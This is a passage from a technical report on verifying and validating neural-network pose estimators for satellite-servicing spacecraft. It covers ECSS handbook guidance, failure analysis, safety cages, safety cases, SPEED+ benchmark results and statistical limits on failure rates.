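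Another measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the test images activate. It resembles code coverage in conventional software. ECSS calls it only a proxy for test effectiveness, and images that activate every unit may still omit the shadow that causes a flip.

In statistical testing, engineers draw test cases from a model of the expected conditions and calculate how confident they can be that the network meets its specification. ECSS doesn't say how many cases are enough and describes the question as a subject of current research. It is cautious about mathematical proofs, which it considers difficult even for small networks.

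Radiation can flip bits in the flight computer's memory, so ECSS suggests flipping bits in the network's parameters and measuring the effect. Developers often have to compress a network to fit the flight computer, by removing some of its parameters or storing them with less precision. ECSS advises repeating the earlier evaluation and tests on the compressed network, and measuring its speed, memory use and power consumption on the flight hardware.

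The handbook gives a rule-of-thumb pass mark for classification networks, based on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, but sets none for pose networks, whose errors are in metres and degrees. The limits for pose errors have to come from the mission, for example from how much misalignment the gripper tolerates.

### Failure mode analysis

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and how each failure affects the whole system. ECSS recommends one as a minimum for any system that contains machine learning. Engineers can treat the network as a black box, because the analysis concerns its inputs and outputs. The table applies ECSS's list of failure modes to a pose pipeline, with invented examples.

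| Failure mode | Example in a pose pipeline | Possible effect on the servicer |
|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | The network finds no target in eclipse | The filter relies on predicted motion, and the servicer retreats if the gap lasts |
| Function performed wrongly | The network returns a mirrored pose on many successive images | The servicer lines up with the wrong side of the target |
| Wrong timing | The pose arrives two seconds late | The servicer steers by an outdated position |
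| Too little input | Part of the target is outside the frame | PnP has few keypoints, and the estimated range becomes unstable |
| Incorrect input value | The crop is centred on a bright patch of the Earth | The network places keypoints on the wrong object |
| Input out of range | Glare saturates the camera | The output becomes unpredictable |
| Type mismatch | The software misreads the camera's pixel format | The network receives a garbled image |

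The analysis makes engineers consider that a component may keep running but give wrong answers, which DART's team had not considered. However, its single line for "performed wrongly" covers everything from a one-degree error to a lasting flip. Someone still has to work out which wrong answers are plausible and how long they would last.

An extended version of the analysis also ranks each failure by its probability. Engineers can estimate that probability for a valve or circuit from records of past failures, but no comparable record exists for mirrored poses in orbit.

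### The safety cage

If the analysis finds a failure with critical or catastrophic consequences, ECSS advises developers to consider ways to reduce the risk. Its main proposal is a safety cage, which is conventional software, and possibly hardware, around a machine-learning component that limits the effects of the component's errors. A warning condition triggers each of the cage's rules while the spacecraft can still avoid a catastrophe. A rule can block an action, for instance by rejecting a pose estimate, or force one, such as a retreat.

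In ECSS's rendezvous example, a network estimates the distance to the target from images, and a Kalman filter, a common type of navigation filter, calculates the bounds within which that distance should lie. If the estimate falls outside the bounds, the cage raises an alarm, and the spacecraft falls back on its other sensors or performs a collision-avoidance manoeuvre.

This check would catch a sudden jump. At a closing speed of 5 cm per second, the distance should shrink by 10 cm between images taken two seconds apart, so an estimate that changes by a metre is clearly wrong. A slow drift is harder to catch. An error that grows by 1 cm per image could stay within the bounds each time but reach a metre after 100 images, by which time the servicer would have moved 10 m closer.

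Whether the cage can detect this drift depends on where the filter gets its measurements, which the example doesn't specify. If the measurements come only from the network, the filter will drift too, and the cage will have the same weakness as DART's collision-avoidance function. The cage in the example also checks only distance, so it could accept a mirrored pose that has the right distance.

ECSS's advice on building a cage is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network could fail at the same time as the first. This rules out some convenient checks. For example, ECSS lists a tool that compares incoming data with data previously given to the network, but for images that comparison often requires a network too. For category B, ECSS suggests that the cage and the network share as little hardware as possible, including memory and power supply.

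A network can still be useful when conventional software can check it, because the check can be much less precise than the network. In ECSS's example of a lunar lander, a cruder conventional algorithm runs alongside the network and gains priority as the ground gets closer. On a servicer, a small laser rangefinder could expose a large range error, though it would provide little information about orientation.

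The cage's limits need careful tuning, because limits that are too tight will interrupt good approaches with false alarms, and limits that are too loose will let dangerous errors through. ECSS also warns that switching to a backup can itself take the spacecraft through unsafe states. A servicer that rejects its pose estimate 3 m from a tumbling satellite still has to move away without hitting a solar panel.

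ECSS advises operators to keep monitoring the network in flight. Its example is a worn image sensor that makes pictures too dark for the software to find the docking target. It recommends logging key data and being able to upload new parameters. A servicer could also run an updated network without acting on its output, for example while circling the target, so engineers can compare it with the old one.

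### The planned standard and ESA's projects

ECSS is planning a full standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. Its chart of engineering standards, current as of October 2025, marks the document as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025). The list of published standards in *Space engineering* (ECSS), which carries a notice from June 2026, does not include it. Until it is published, European projects have no ECSS requirements specific to machine learning.

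For several years, ESA has been funding work on how to test these systems. ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023) concluded that machine learning is effective for autonomy but unsuitable "as-is" for mission-critical systems, and proposed testing it within simulations of the whole system.

A newer ESA project with the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space aims to extend the handbook. The partners intend to write a verification plan, build software to carry it out, and try it on three cases, including vision-based navigation. The project's materials page has only placeholders for code and publications, but ESA lists two related tools there, one that calculates statistical uncertainty bounds and one that attempts formal proofs about networks.

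This work could give developers a common procedure, but they would still need suitable images. *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space* (Wassner, 2026) says that the gap between simulation and real operation continues to make validation difficult.

### The SAFEXPLAIN docking case

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tested a safety architecture on a pose network. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center and five partners developed methods for using AI in safety-critical systems and tested them on one case each from space, cars and railways. The Italian company AIKO led the space case, in which a spacecraft approaches another satellite to dock. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *Towards safely automating space mission operations*, the network estimates the target's position from low-resolution greyscale images with varied lighting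 and backgrounds.

AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, published in October 2025, describes a system running on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, an embedded computer. The system follows a design the project calls Safety Pattern 2, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. The diagnostics check for anomalies, and a separate safety control module continually assesses whether docking is feasible.

In a live demonstration, the team simulated an approach and introduced sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate changes to the network. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly, but gives no number of trials, false-alarm rate or pose error. The demonstration therefore shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliably.

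The chosen faults are also easy to detect. A delayed frame can be recognised from its time stamp, and strong noise is visible in the image. The account does not mention a harder case, in which the network returns a plausible but mirrored pose from a clean, on-time image. AIKO concludes that trustworthy autonomy in space is already deployable, but one demonstration with chosen faults cannot support such a strong claim.

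### Building a safety argument with AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. It explains how test results, failure analyses and monitors fit together and what they leave out, since they don't show safety by themselves. MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs set out to write a safety case for software that monitors spacecraft telemetry, following the example of autonomous vehicles. They suggest defining what the AI does and where it operates, studying its behaviour there, and then building the case.

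AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a more detailed method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument along with the evidence for it:

- Scoping sets out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the machine-learning component, and in what environment.
- The requirements stage turns these into measurable demands on the component. "Do not approach the wrong side" might become a limit on the rate of flips.
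- The data stage justifies the choice of data for training and testing.
- In the learning stage, developers justify the type of model and how they trained it.
- Verification tests the model against its requirements, using data that the developers did not have during training.
- Deployment covers how the component works within the full system, including what happens when it makes a mistake.

The York researchers and Craft Prospect, a small-satellite company in Glasgow, applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. They considered hazards such as missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place. They described the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component.

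The same structure would work for a pose network, but the evidence would be harder to get. Earth-observation satellites photograph fires regularly, and people can check on the ground whether a fire was real. A servicer may be the first spacecraft to photograph its target up close, and it may have only seconds to recognise a mistake. A well-structured safety argument can still rely on unrepresentative images. AMLAS also starts from the safety requirements for the whole system, so somebody has to work those out first.

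### An illustrative safety argument for one pose network

The following skeleton is an illustration, not an official template. In it, a hypothetical servicer uses a keypoint network from 20 m away from its target until the point of no return. The top claim is that wrong pose estimates will cause a collision in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches. That limit is a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 that ESA's guidelines set for the total collision probability.

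| Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The team has stated the conditions in which the network will work, and the servicer will stay within them. | Analysis of the trajectory, lighting and target motion; inspection of the target's condition on arrival; a rule that stops the approach if conditions change |
| The test images represent those conditions. | A count of images for each combination of conditions; comparisons of rendered images with laboratory and flight images; records showing that the test images are independent of the training images |
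| The network produces a dangerous run of wrong poses in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. | Tests on complete image sequences, with flips and the worst lighting reported separately; disturbance tests; statistical bounds |
| The version on the flight computer performs as well as the version in those tests. | Repeated tests after compression; timing measurements on flight hardware; bit-flip tests |
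| The safety cage fails to prevent a collision in fewer than 1 in 100 of the dangerous runs. | Tests with the cage, filter and thrusters in the loop; proof that the cage does not depend on the network's output; analysis of the time needed to retreat |

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the top claim, since 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. The calculation is valid only if the cage's failure rate applies to the errors the network actually makes. A cage that stops 99% of artificial jumps may stop far fewer slow, consistent errors.

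Testing the network's error rate would also take a lot of images. At one image every two seconds, an hour-long approach produces 1,800, so 1,000 approaches produce 1.8 million. Even if none of those approaches contained a dangerous run, that would be weak evidence for a rate below 1 in 1,000 approaches, because a network with exactly that rate would have about a 37% chance of passing. A renderer could supply many more approaches, but a laboratory would struggle to.

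The claim that the test images are representative is probably the hardest to support before launch. Without it, a cautious reviewer might assume a dangerous run on every approach. To meet the same top claim, the cage would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of those runs, a thousand times less often than in the original argument.

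## Tests on rendered and laboratory images

Most published results on pose networks use one set of laboratory photographs, from the SPEED+ dataset, so they depend on how its makers produced the images and which ones they left out.

### SPEED and the 2019 competition

SPEED+ is the successor to SPEED, the dataset that Stanford University built for the 2019 competition. Both show the satellite Tango. For SPEED, Sharma and D'Amico rendered 15,000 images, half of them with photographs of the Earth as the background, and took 300 photographs of a full-size mock-up. They trained their own network only on rendered images. Its mean orientation error was 8.4 degrees on new rendered images and 18.2 degrees on the photographs. Its position error was smaller on the photographs, but only because the camera was closer to the target.

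The competition drew 48 teams and ranked them by their scores on rendered images. Kisantal and colleagues report that UniAdelaide won and EPFL_cvlab did best on the photographs. Most teams did worse on the photographs than on the rendered images. Three did better, possibly because the photographs covered only a limited range of poses. With so few photographs from such similar viewpoints, SPEED could show that a synthetic-to-real gap existed but not reliably measure its size.

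### Making the SPEED+ images

Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) created the *SPEED+* dataset to measure the gap between rendered and laboratory images. It has 59,960 rendered images for training and validation, and 9,531 photographs of a half-size Tango mock-up for testing.

The photographs were taken in a room 8 m long. One robot arm, fixed to the floor, holds the mock-up, and another moves the camera along a rail on the ceiling. A half-size satellite at 5 m looks as large as the real one at 10 m, which presumably explains why images taken in this room are labelled with ranges of up to 10 m.

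The researchers drew 10,000 random poses, with every orientation equally likely, and divided them into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own lighting. For seven groups they used light boxes, diffuse panels that imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth. These photographs form the "lightbox" set. For the other three groups they used an arc lamp with a mirror that produces a parallel beam as strong as sunlight in orbit, and they moved the lamp for each group. These photographs form the "sunlamp" set, which has harder shadows and far more glare.

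Next, the researchers edited the images to remove the laboratory. In the lightbox set, they replaced the background with stars or photographs of the Earth. In the sunlamp set, they painted over the robot arm and other equipment but left the glare around the mock-up. Both sets still show traces of the laboratory, such as infrared markers and mounting holes on the mock-up that do not appear in the rendered images.

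They then discarded 260 lightbox images and 209 sunlamp images by hand. In most of the discarded lightbox images, the new background did not line up with the edges of the satellite. In the discarded sunlamp images, either the editing had failed to hide reflections from the robot arm or the glare was so strong that a person could not even roughly judge the pose. This left 6,740 lightbox and 2,791 sunlamp images.

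### How the laboratory knows the true pose

A test photograph is useful only if its pose label is more accurate than the network's estimate. Twelve motion-capture cameras track infrared markers on the mock-up and the camera, and the robot arms record their own positions. Park and colleagues used both kinds of measurement to calibrate the room, and they use both to calculate each pose label.

The precision of the labels is estimated at 0.169 degrees in orientation and 2.173 mm per metre of range in position, or about 2 cm at 10 m. The 2021 competition counted errors below these limits as zero, since they could just as well be errors in the labels.

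The orientation labels are still precise enough, because the best mean error so far is about seven times the limit of their precision. Position errors are closer to that limit. The most accurate system, by Church and Nikolian, has a median position error of 2.5 cm on lightbox and 3.4 cm on sunlamp, at ranges of 2.5 to 9.6 m. The position labels are accurate only to within 0.5 to 2 cm at those ranges, so it would be hard to tell if another network were much better.

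### The size of the gap in 2021

Park and colleagues trained three existing networks on the rendered images and tested them on the photographs. The best of the three, which located keypoints with heatmaps, had a mean orientation error of 1.5 degrees on rendered images, 34.7 degrees on lightbox and 47.8 degrees on sunlamp. The worst had errors of 7.8, 65.1 and 93.0 degrees. Guessing orientations at random would give a mean error of about 126 degrees.

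One of the networks failed on the laboratory photographs because what it had learned from rendered images did not carry over, not because the photographs were too difficult. When the researchers trained it on part of each laboratory set and tested it on the rest, its error fell from 44.5 to 6.2 degrees on lightbox and from 81.0 to 5.3 degrees on sunlamp. The photographs therefore contain enough information to find the pose, and the labels are consistent enough to learn from.

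### The 2021 competition

The second competition ran from October 2021 to March 2022 and ranked teams separately on the lightbox and sunlamp photographs. The organisers released the photographs without their pose labels, and the leading teams used them in training.

The team TangoUnchained won the lightbox category with a mean orientation error of 3.19 degrees, and lava1302 won the sunlamp category with 2.73 degrees. Park and D'Amico explain that both teams used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish predictions on rendered images from predictions on photographs, while the pose network is trained to make the two kinds of prediction indistinguishable. The lava1302 team also used self-training, in which the network estimates poses for the unlabelled photographs and then trains on those estimates as if they were correct.

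Part of this success was specific to the lighting. On lightbox, lava1302 had an error of 6.66 degrees, more than twice its sunlamp error. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), by the team that came second in both categories, describes training a separate model for each set. A servicer's developers could not do this before launch. The competition showed that a team can close most of the gap if it already has the test images, which is a much easier problem than a mission faces.

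### Closing the gap with rendered images alone

Later researchers mostly tried to train networks without the photographs. SPNv2, a network from Stanford, performs several tasks at once, including locating keypoints, estimating the pose directly and outlining the target. The tasks share most of the network, so it has to learn features useful for all of them. Its designers also heavily altered the rendered training images, a technique called data augmentation.

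SPNv2 had errors of 5.58 degrees on lightbox and 9.79 degrees on sunlamp. Park and D'Amico list these figures for training without laboratory images, but Church and Nikolian list the same figures as including a refinement step that used some laboratory images.

EagerNet, which Ulmer and colleagues published in 2023, reached orientation errors of 1.75 and 2.66 degrees and won both categories of a follow-up competition. For each pixel, it predicts which point on the satellite's surface is visible there and how far off that prediction is likely to be. This gives it many more matches between the image and the 3D model than looking for 11 keypoints would, so a patch of glare spoils only some of them. It then generates several candidate poses and refines them. It needs only an approximate 3D model of the target.

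EagerNet's developers did not train it on any photographs, but they used their knowledge of the laboratory images to design some of the augmentation specifically for them, as Park and D'Amico note. A mission team would have to guess what its own images will look like.

SPNv3, Park and D'Amico's own network from 2024, is simpler. It uses a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, to produce heatmaps for Tango's 11 keypoints. The largest version had errors of 2.18 and 3.61 degrees. Averaging the heatmaps of three separately trained copies reduced these to 2.03 and 3.40 degrees. These errors are slightly larger than EagerNet's, but the study is more informative about what narrows the gap between rendered and laboratory images because it varies one part of the design at a time.

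### Why augmentation and pretraining help

An image network can learn to recognise an object by its texture or by its shape. Park and D'Amico cite a 2019 finding that standard networks rely heavily on texture. This is a problem for a pose network because the satellite has the same shape in rendered images and photographs, but not the same texture. If the training images show the satellite with many different textures, the network has to rely more on shape.

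SPNv3's training alters images in three ways, in addition to ordinary changes to brightness, blur and noise. Style augmentation repaints an image in a random artistic style. DeepAugment passes the image through another network while randomly disturbing that network's internal calculations. RandConv applies a random filter that distorts fine detail.

In one comparison, adding all three reduced the error of a small version of the network from 6.5 to 4.7 degrees on lightbox and from 13.2 to 8.5 degrees on sunlamp. Its error on rendered images rose from 0.64 to 0.72 degrees. A team choosing between the two versions by testing on rendered images would therefore have picked the one that did worse on photographs.

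The same problem affects the choice of network, because a design that is more accurate on rendered images can be less accurate on laboratory images. Park and D'Amico compared about 30 designs under the same training conditions. One had an orientation error of 0.80 degrees on rendered images and 14.7 degrees on the sunlamp laboratory images, while another had errors of 0.94 and 10.6 degrees.

Legrand and colleagues point out that augmentation that edits a finished image cannot change the satellite's appearance in three dimensions. They instead train a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's shape and appearance from images and can draw it from new viewpoints. They vary the appearance while keeping the shape fixed, which produces training images with different lighting and colours. They report that adding these to a large rendered dataset makes a pose network more accurate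 on images unlike those it trained on.

Pretraining means training a network on a large collection of ordinary photographs before teaching it to estimate poses. Pretraining the small SPNv3 network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reduced its error from 41.6 to 5.0 degrees on lightbox and from 65.7 to 8.8 degrees on sunlamp.

Pretraining also reduced the error on rendered images, from 6.4 to 0.75 degrees, about as large a factor as on the laboratory images, so the benefit may not come mainly from having seen real shadows and camera noise. Much of it may arise because 48,000 rendered images are too few to train a transformer from scratch. A comparison of two pretraining recipes on the same photographs is better evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar images. The newer recipe reduced the error by 14% on rendered images and by 33% on sunlamp images, so better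 pretraining does seem to help most where the images are unfamiliar.

Doubling the width and height of the crop from 224 to 448 pixels, along with a small change to the training heatmaps, also reduced the error on the sunlamp images from 8.3 to 4.5 degrees.

### The 2026 result

Church and Nikolian kept most of SPNv3's design but replaced its main network with DINOv3, which Meta had pretrained on unlabeled images. The largest version they used has 840 million parameters, about ten times as many as the largest SPNv3. They left DINOv3's original parameters unchanged and trained small added components, a method called LoRA. This training used only rendered images of Tango.

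One team's best system had mean orientation errors of 1.17 degrees on the lightbox images and 1.56 degrees on the sunlamp images, the lowest the team knows of. The table shows how errors on these two image sets have fallen since 2021.

| System | Trained on laboratory photographs? | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three original networks (2021) | No | 34.7° | 47.8° |
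| TangoUnchained (2022) | Yes, without labels | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 (2022) | Yes, without labels | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| SPNv2 (2023) | Accounts differ | 5.58° | 9.79° |
| EagerNet (2023) | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| SPNv3, largest version, three copies (2024) | No | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| Church and Nikolian (2026) | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

For a docking point 2 m from the satellite's centre, the improvement on sunlamp reduces the largest possible shift from about 1.6 m to 5 cm.

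Church and Nikolian also ran controls to find the source of the improvement. When they left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only the part that draws the heatmaps, 18% of lightbox images and 29% of sunlamp images produced flips. A small modern network with LoRA did worse than an older small network that they trained in full. A different large network with LoRA did almost as well as the DINOv3 version of similar size. The gain therefore seems to require both a large pretrained network and some adaptation of its internal layers. Going from 300 million to 840 million parameters reduced the error by a further 15 to 30%.

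Bergia and colleagues also tried DINOv3 at about the same time, using smaller crops and a smaller version of the model. According to Church and Nikolian, the group's best errors were 2.57 and 3.25 degrees, even though it also trained on unlabelled laboratory images. Networks that output the pose directly remain much less accurate, including the one in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026), which is designed to separate out the effects of lighting.

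The best-scoring method needs a lot of computation because it combines three trained networks, each of which processes the image in four rotated positions, for a total of twelve passes. On the small embedded computer that Church and Nikolian tested, a batch of four passes took 0.5 seconds at full power and 1.6 seconds at the lowest power setting. Twelve passes would take roughly 1.5 seconds at full power and 4.9 seconds at the lowest setting, compared with the two seconds per image that Park and D'Amico use as their reference. One network with four passes is almost as accurate on lightbox, with an error of about 1.2 degrees. On sunlamp, three such networks that differed only in their random starting values had errors ranging from 1.49 to 1.79 degrees.

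### Mean error and flips

Church and Nikolian are unusual in reporting flips separately from the mean error. Their best system flipped on 0.10% of lightbox images and 0.21% of sunlamp images, a total of 13 flips in 9,531 photographs.

Progress on lightbox is greater than the mean error suggests. The small baseline network, which resembles SPNv3, had a mean error of 3.60 degrees and flipped on 1.5% of the images. The best system's mean error is about a third of the baseline's, but its flip rate is about a fifteenth.

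The remaining flips are hard to catch with simple checks. Church and Nikolian considered rejecting estimates with an implausible distance, but this would catch only one flip in each set. Many of the flips are mirrored poses at about the right distance.

The network's confidence score was more useful. In a single-pass version of the large network, the typical score was above 0.9 for correct estimates and below 0.4 for flipped ones. Rejecting the 2% of images with the lowest scores removed every flip. However, the researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results on the same photographs, so a mission would need to test it on new ones. At that rate, an hour-long approach with an image every two seconds would lose 36 images, probably in clusters when the light is bad.

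### What a SPEED+ score leaves out

The researchers used the true pose to crop the images given to SPNv3 and to Church and Nikolian's system. Park and D'Amico acknowledge that such a crop already contains most of the information about the target's position, so they expected very small position errors. A perfect crop also limits how far a keypoint can be misplaced, because the network cannot put it on a bright patch of the Earth outside the crop. EagerNet and the competition entries had to find the target themselves, so the comparison in the table favours the two systems that received crops.

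SPEED+ has no separate set of photographs for tuning, so researchers have generally used the test photographs to choose settings, which the ECSS handbook advises against. Church and Nikolian did this too, but as a check they also used only the even-numbered photographs to choose the settings for running the network, then scored it on the odd-numbered ones. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, close to the main results, so this part of the tuning seems to have done little harm.

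Since 2021, researchers have kept and published the methods that work on these photographs, so some of those methods may suit this laboratory better than orbit. The check can't detect this more gradual kind of tuning, because both halves show the same mock-up under the same lamps.

The makers' removal of 209 sunlamp images could have hidden failures. If the 2026 system had flipped on all of them, its flip rate on the original 3,000 would have been about 7% instead of 0.2%. This is the worst case, since some of those images had only editing faults. But the system's actual failures were often on nearly black or glare-saturated images, and nobody will remove the images that a person finds unreadable from a servicer's camera feed.

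The lighting varies less than one might expect from the number of photographs. The lamp illuminates every side of the mock-up because the mock-up can turn to any orientation, but the camera always views it from roughly the same direction in the room. The three lamp positions therefore provide only about three angles between the light, the target and the camera, and this angle largely determines how much of the visible surface is in shadow. None of the ten set-ups combines the lamp with the light boxes, although a satellite over the sunlit side of the Earth receives direct and reflected light together.

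All the laboratory photographs in SPEED+ show one mock-up of one satellite, Tango. A manufacturer built it from the same kind of 3D model that the rendering software uses, and its main features match the design to within 1.6 mm. Its solar cells are printed vinyl. An old satellite with torn insulation or a bent antenna would differ from its model in ways this test doesn't cover. A good SPEED+ score is therefore evidence that a training method can work, but each mission would still have to repeat the test with a mock-up of its own target. Park and colleagues found that one early network made errors of similar size on the laboratory photographs and on 25 flight images of Tango, which gives some support for using laboratory photographs in place of flight images.

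### A statistically balanced test set

Testing on rendered images can't establish whether a network will work on real photographs, but it allows much tighter control over what the test covers. Gallet, Marabotto and Chambon (2024) used rendered images in *Exploring AI-Based Satellite Pose Estimation*. They also doubt that a laboratory can reproduce sunlight well enough, because air scatters the light and a parallel beam is practical only for small targets.

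One dataset contains 120,000 rendered images of Sentinel-3, an Earth-observation satellite, on an invented mission. The viewing directions are spread evenly over a sphere, the target's place in the image varies, and the dates are sampled across a whole year. The rendering also simulates the camera in detail, from the light that reaches each pixel to sensor noise.

There are two sets of 20,000 test images. The nominal set has the expected conditions. In the perturbed set, the exposure time varies from half to twice the ideal, one source of sensor noise doubles, surface reflectance drops by up to half, and the insulation foil has five patterns of wrinkles instead of one. Comparing results on the two sets shows how sensitive a network is to these changes.

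Gallet and colleagues also avoid mean errors. They report a size of error that 90% of the estimates stay within, and they model how the spread of errors grows with the distance z:

σ(z) = a + bz + cz²

Once a, b and c are fitted to the test results, an engineer can use them to estimate the network's accuracy at 5 m and at 30 m, which a single average does not allow.

The tests used a small version of SPNv2, which estimates the pose both from keypoints and directly. With cropping, the keypoint method's 90% error was 7 degrees on the nominal set and 10 degrees on the perturbed set. The direct method's errors were 14 and 16 degrees.

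The keypoint method had more outliers, though. The researchers assumed that errors follow a bell curve and defined outliers as errors beyond the limit that should contain 99% of them. On the nominal set, 30% of the keypoint estimates and 15% of the direct estimates were outliers. Not all of these errors are large, because the limit is tight when most estimates are good. But many navigation filters also assume a bell curve, and they would be overconfident with either method.

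To estimate a mission's failure rate, a team has to weight the results from a balanced test set by the time the servicer will spend in each condition. Suppose a network flips on 1% of images in one-tenth of the conditions and never in the others. Its flip rate is 0.1% on a balanced set, but 0.5% on an approach that spends half its time in those conditions.

The dataset also excludes some conditions, including eclipses, the Sun close to the camera's view, and a target that extends beyond the frame. These are reasonable limits for an operational design domain, but the last one excludes the final metres of many approaches. The renderer doesn't yet model stray light inside the camera or motion blur. Gallet and colleagues consider it mandatory to test with real images in a robotic laboratory.

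### How low a failure rate 9,531 images can support

Even if SPEED+ represented orbit perfectly, its size would limit what it could prove. Suppose a team tests a network on n independent images and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

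(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 9,531 SPEED+ images could not rule out a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At one image every two seconds, that rate would mean a failure about every 1.8 hours.

The 2026 system failed on 13 images, or 0.14%, and the corresponding upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.22%. On sunlamp alone, it failed on 6 of 2,791 images, and the limit is about 0.42%, twice the observed rate.

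These limits apply only to more photographs from the same laboratory, not to images from a new source. More elaborate statistical guarantees are restricted in the same way. Chenni and colleagues found that such guarantees did not transfer between SPEED+'s rendered images and its photographs.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. That is reasonable for SPEED+, because its makers drew each pose at random, but not for an approach, in which each image closely resembles the one before. Suppose an hour-long approach produces 1,800 images but only 20 substantially different views. The 9,000 images from five approaches without a failure would then count as only about 100 independent ones. The upper limit would be 3%, which is 90 times the limit for 9,000 independent images.

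Counting whole approaches is safer. In the illustrative safety argument, dangerous runs of wrong poses were limited to fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. To support that limit with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous run, or 5.4 million images.

SPEED+ can't show how failures would be spread over an approach. A flip rate of 0.14% means an average of about 2.5 flips per hour-long approach. Every approach could have two or three isolated flips, which a navigation filter could reject, or 99 approaches out of 100 could have none and the other could have about 250 in a row, lasting more than eight minutes. The link between failures and bad lighting makes long runs plausible. Testing this requires complete image sequences, such as those in SHIRT, another Stanford dataset. Park and D'Amico describe it as containing lightbox images from simulated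 approaches.

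## Tests of the changes a network meets in orbit

A good SPEED+ score shows that a network can estimate position and orientation from photographs of one clean mock-up under two kinds of laboratory lighting. In orbit, the light, the camera and the target can all differ from those in the training images. Engineers also compress the network to fit the flight computer, and radiation can corrupt its memory. Researchers have tested many of these changes one at a time, often only on rendered images.

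### What changes the image

| Cause | What it does to the image | What can go wrong | What engineers know before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight with no air to scatter it | Shaded parts turn black, with hard edges | Keypoints disappear, and the edge of a shadow looks like the edge of a panel | The Sun's direction at each stage of the approach |
| Earth in the background | Bright cloud and coastline surround the target | The network places keypoints on the Earth | When the Earth will be in view, but not the cloud pattern |
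| Glare and lens flare | Saturated pixels spill into their neighbours, and bright ghosts appear elsewhere | Glare hides keypoints, and ghosts resemble parts of the target | The Sun angles that cause it |
| Sensor noise and dead pixels | Grain, and specks that stay in the same place in every frame | Keypoints shift by a few pixels | The noise at launch, but not how many pixels will fail |
| Contamination on the lens | Haze lowers the contrast, or a speck hides the same patch in every frame | The same keypoints go missing for many images in a row | Very little |
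| Ageing of the target | Surfaces fade or darken, and foil wrinkles | A network that relies on texture loses its cues | General trends from other satellites |
| Damage to the target | A part is bent, torn or missing | The network reports the tip of an antenna that has gone | Often nothing until the servicer arrives |
| An inaccurate 3D model | The real target looks slightly different from its renderings | PnP matches correct pixels to wrong 3D positions | The likely size of the error, if good drawings survive |

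A small difference between the target and its 3D model can cause a larger pose error than a large difference. The camera described earlier has a focal length of about 3,000 pixels. At a range of 10 m, an antenna tip bent 20 cm out of place can appear 60 pixels from its predicted location, so RANSAC will probably discard it. A tip that has moved 2 cm is off by 6 pixels at most, so RANSAC may keep it, and it will then bias the estimated pose.

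### Which changes engineers can list before launch

Engineers can prepare for a change if they know its form and approximate strength. They can calculate the Sun's direction from the planned approach and measure noise and lens flare with the flight camera on the ground. Gallet and colleagues' perturbed test set covers changes of this kind by altering exposure, noise and foil. Dead pixels are harder to prepare for because engineers know what they look like but not how many there will be, though a team can still choose an upper limit and test up to it. Such faults are worth testing for because, according to practitioners cited in *Machine Learning in Space* (2024), radiation disturbances are very common in images from operational spacecraft.

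Damage to the target can take too many forms to list. A team could render the satellite with each antenna missing in turn, but not with every possible tear in its insulation. Deposits on the camera lens also vary too much to list. Evidence about these changes has to come after launch, from inspecting the target on arrival or from a runtime monitor that flags unfamiliar images.

Even a change on the list may be hard to reproduce. In *Render-to-real image dataset and CNN pose estimation for down-link restricted spacecraft missions*, Price, Uno and colleagues (2023) photographed a model satellite in a dark room under a single lamp with parallel rays and rendered the same scene. The rendering reproduced the shadows very accurately but not the way light spreads from bright areas into their surroundings, and the photograph had far more pixels at maximum brightness than the rendering.

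The researchers then added blur, artificial bleeding, noise and random shapes, and compared how often each brightness level occurred in the two images. On their scale, where zero means identical, the difference for the insulation foil fell from 0.36 to 0.15. However, they altered the photograph as well as the rendering, and blurring both can make them more alike without making the rendering more realistic. The measure also ignores where the bright pixels are.

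### Retraining on selected images

If engineers can't anticipate a change, they can try to retrain the network after the change appears. Supplying the correct pose for each new image is expensive, so it matters which images they choose. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for comparing ways to choose them.

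The images come from ExoRomper, a simulated dataset from The Aerospace Corporation that imitates the view from an experiment on the small satellite Slingshot 1, whose cameras face a movable model spacecraft. The researchers trained a pose network on 300 images, all set against empty space. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 images each, which mixed views against empty space, views against the Earth and views with lens flare. To simulate an ageing sensor, they raised the share of faulty pixels over the sequence to as much as 10%. After each batch, a selection rule picked images for labelling, and the researchers retrained the network on them before the next batch.

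Their selection rule starts from a measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Training fixes some combinations of a network's weights firmly, because changing them would alter its answers on the training images, and leaves other combinations loose. The rule describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights by a matrix,

Σ = (M·F + I/ε²)⁻¹

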